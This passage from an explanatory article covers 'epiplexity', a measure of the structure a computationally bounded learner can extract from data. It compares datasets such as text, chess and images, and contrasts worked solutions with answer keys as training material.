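Finzi and colleagues admit that the area under the curve is a heuristic. A stricter method, usually two to ten times slower, trains a second network on text generated by the first and counts the bits needed to pass on what the first has learned. The heuristic's estimates tend to be several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

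With the stricter method, the researchers compared web text, records of chess games and small images, using the same amount of computing for each. The images had the most total information but the least epiplexity, because more than 99% of their information was unpredictable detail in the pixels. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess. Estimates for a trillion tokens and a computing budget like that of a large language model also put text first and images last. The researchers suggest that text's high epiplexity is why training on it transfers to so many other tasks. But the comparison depends partly on how the images are encoded, because a coarser encoding that dropped fine detail raised their epiplexity considerably.

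As Finzi and colleagues stress, epiplexity also doesn't indicate which tasks the learned structure will help with. A corpus of chess games has high epiplexity but would be of little use to someone counting rolls. Code surely has a lot of structure to learn, but when Zhao, Fang and colleagues removed standalone code from their corpus, their models got better at competition mathematics.

### Three pages

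The measures give different results for a page of random digits, a page of word problems with full working, and the same problems with only the final answers.

| Page | Shannon entropy | Kolmogorov complexity | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | Very high | Very high | Almost none |
| Problems with working | Low, from the choice of numbers | Low: the numbers, the wording and a short program | The wording and the individual steps, given enough such pages |
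| Problems with answers only | The same as with working | Almost the same as with working | Depends heavily on the reader's computing time |

The first two measures give nearly the same result for the second and third pages, though any teacher would tell them apart. A reader that can do only one operation per token can easily predict each step on the page that shows the working, but the answers on the other page look random to it. A reader that can do three operations per token could learn the calculation from either page.

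A page that shows the working doesn't always have more epiplexity than an answer key. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of cells after many updates. Some networks wrote out the intermediate rows, and others had to give the final row directly. With enough computation, the networks that wrote out the rows apparently found the simple rule and applied it repeatedly, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. The others had to learn a larger collection of shortcuts. Leaving out the working can therefore force a learner to acquire more structure, but for word problems some of that structure might be shortcuts like "every means multiply". High epiplexity for the answer key would not mean that it is the better page to learn from.

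The statement that a text contains the method for solving word problems is incomplete unless it specifies a learner and an amount of computation. PaLM's scores on GSM8K, for example, depended heavily on the model's size and on how much it could write before answering.
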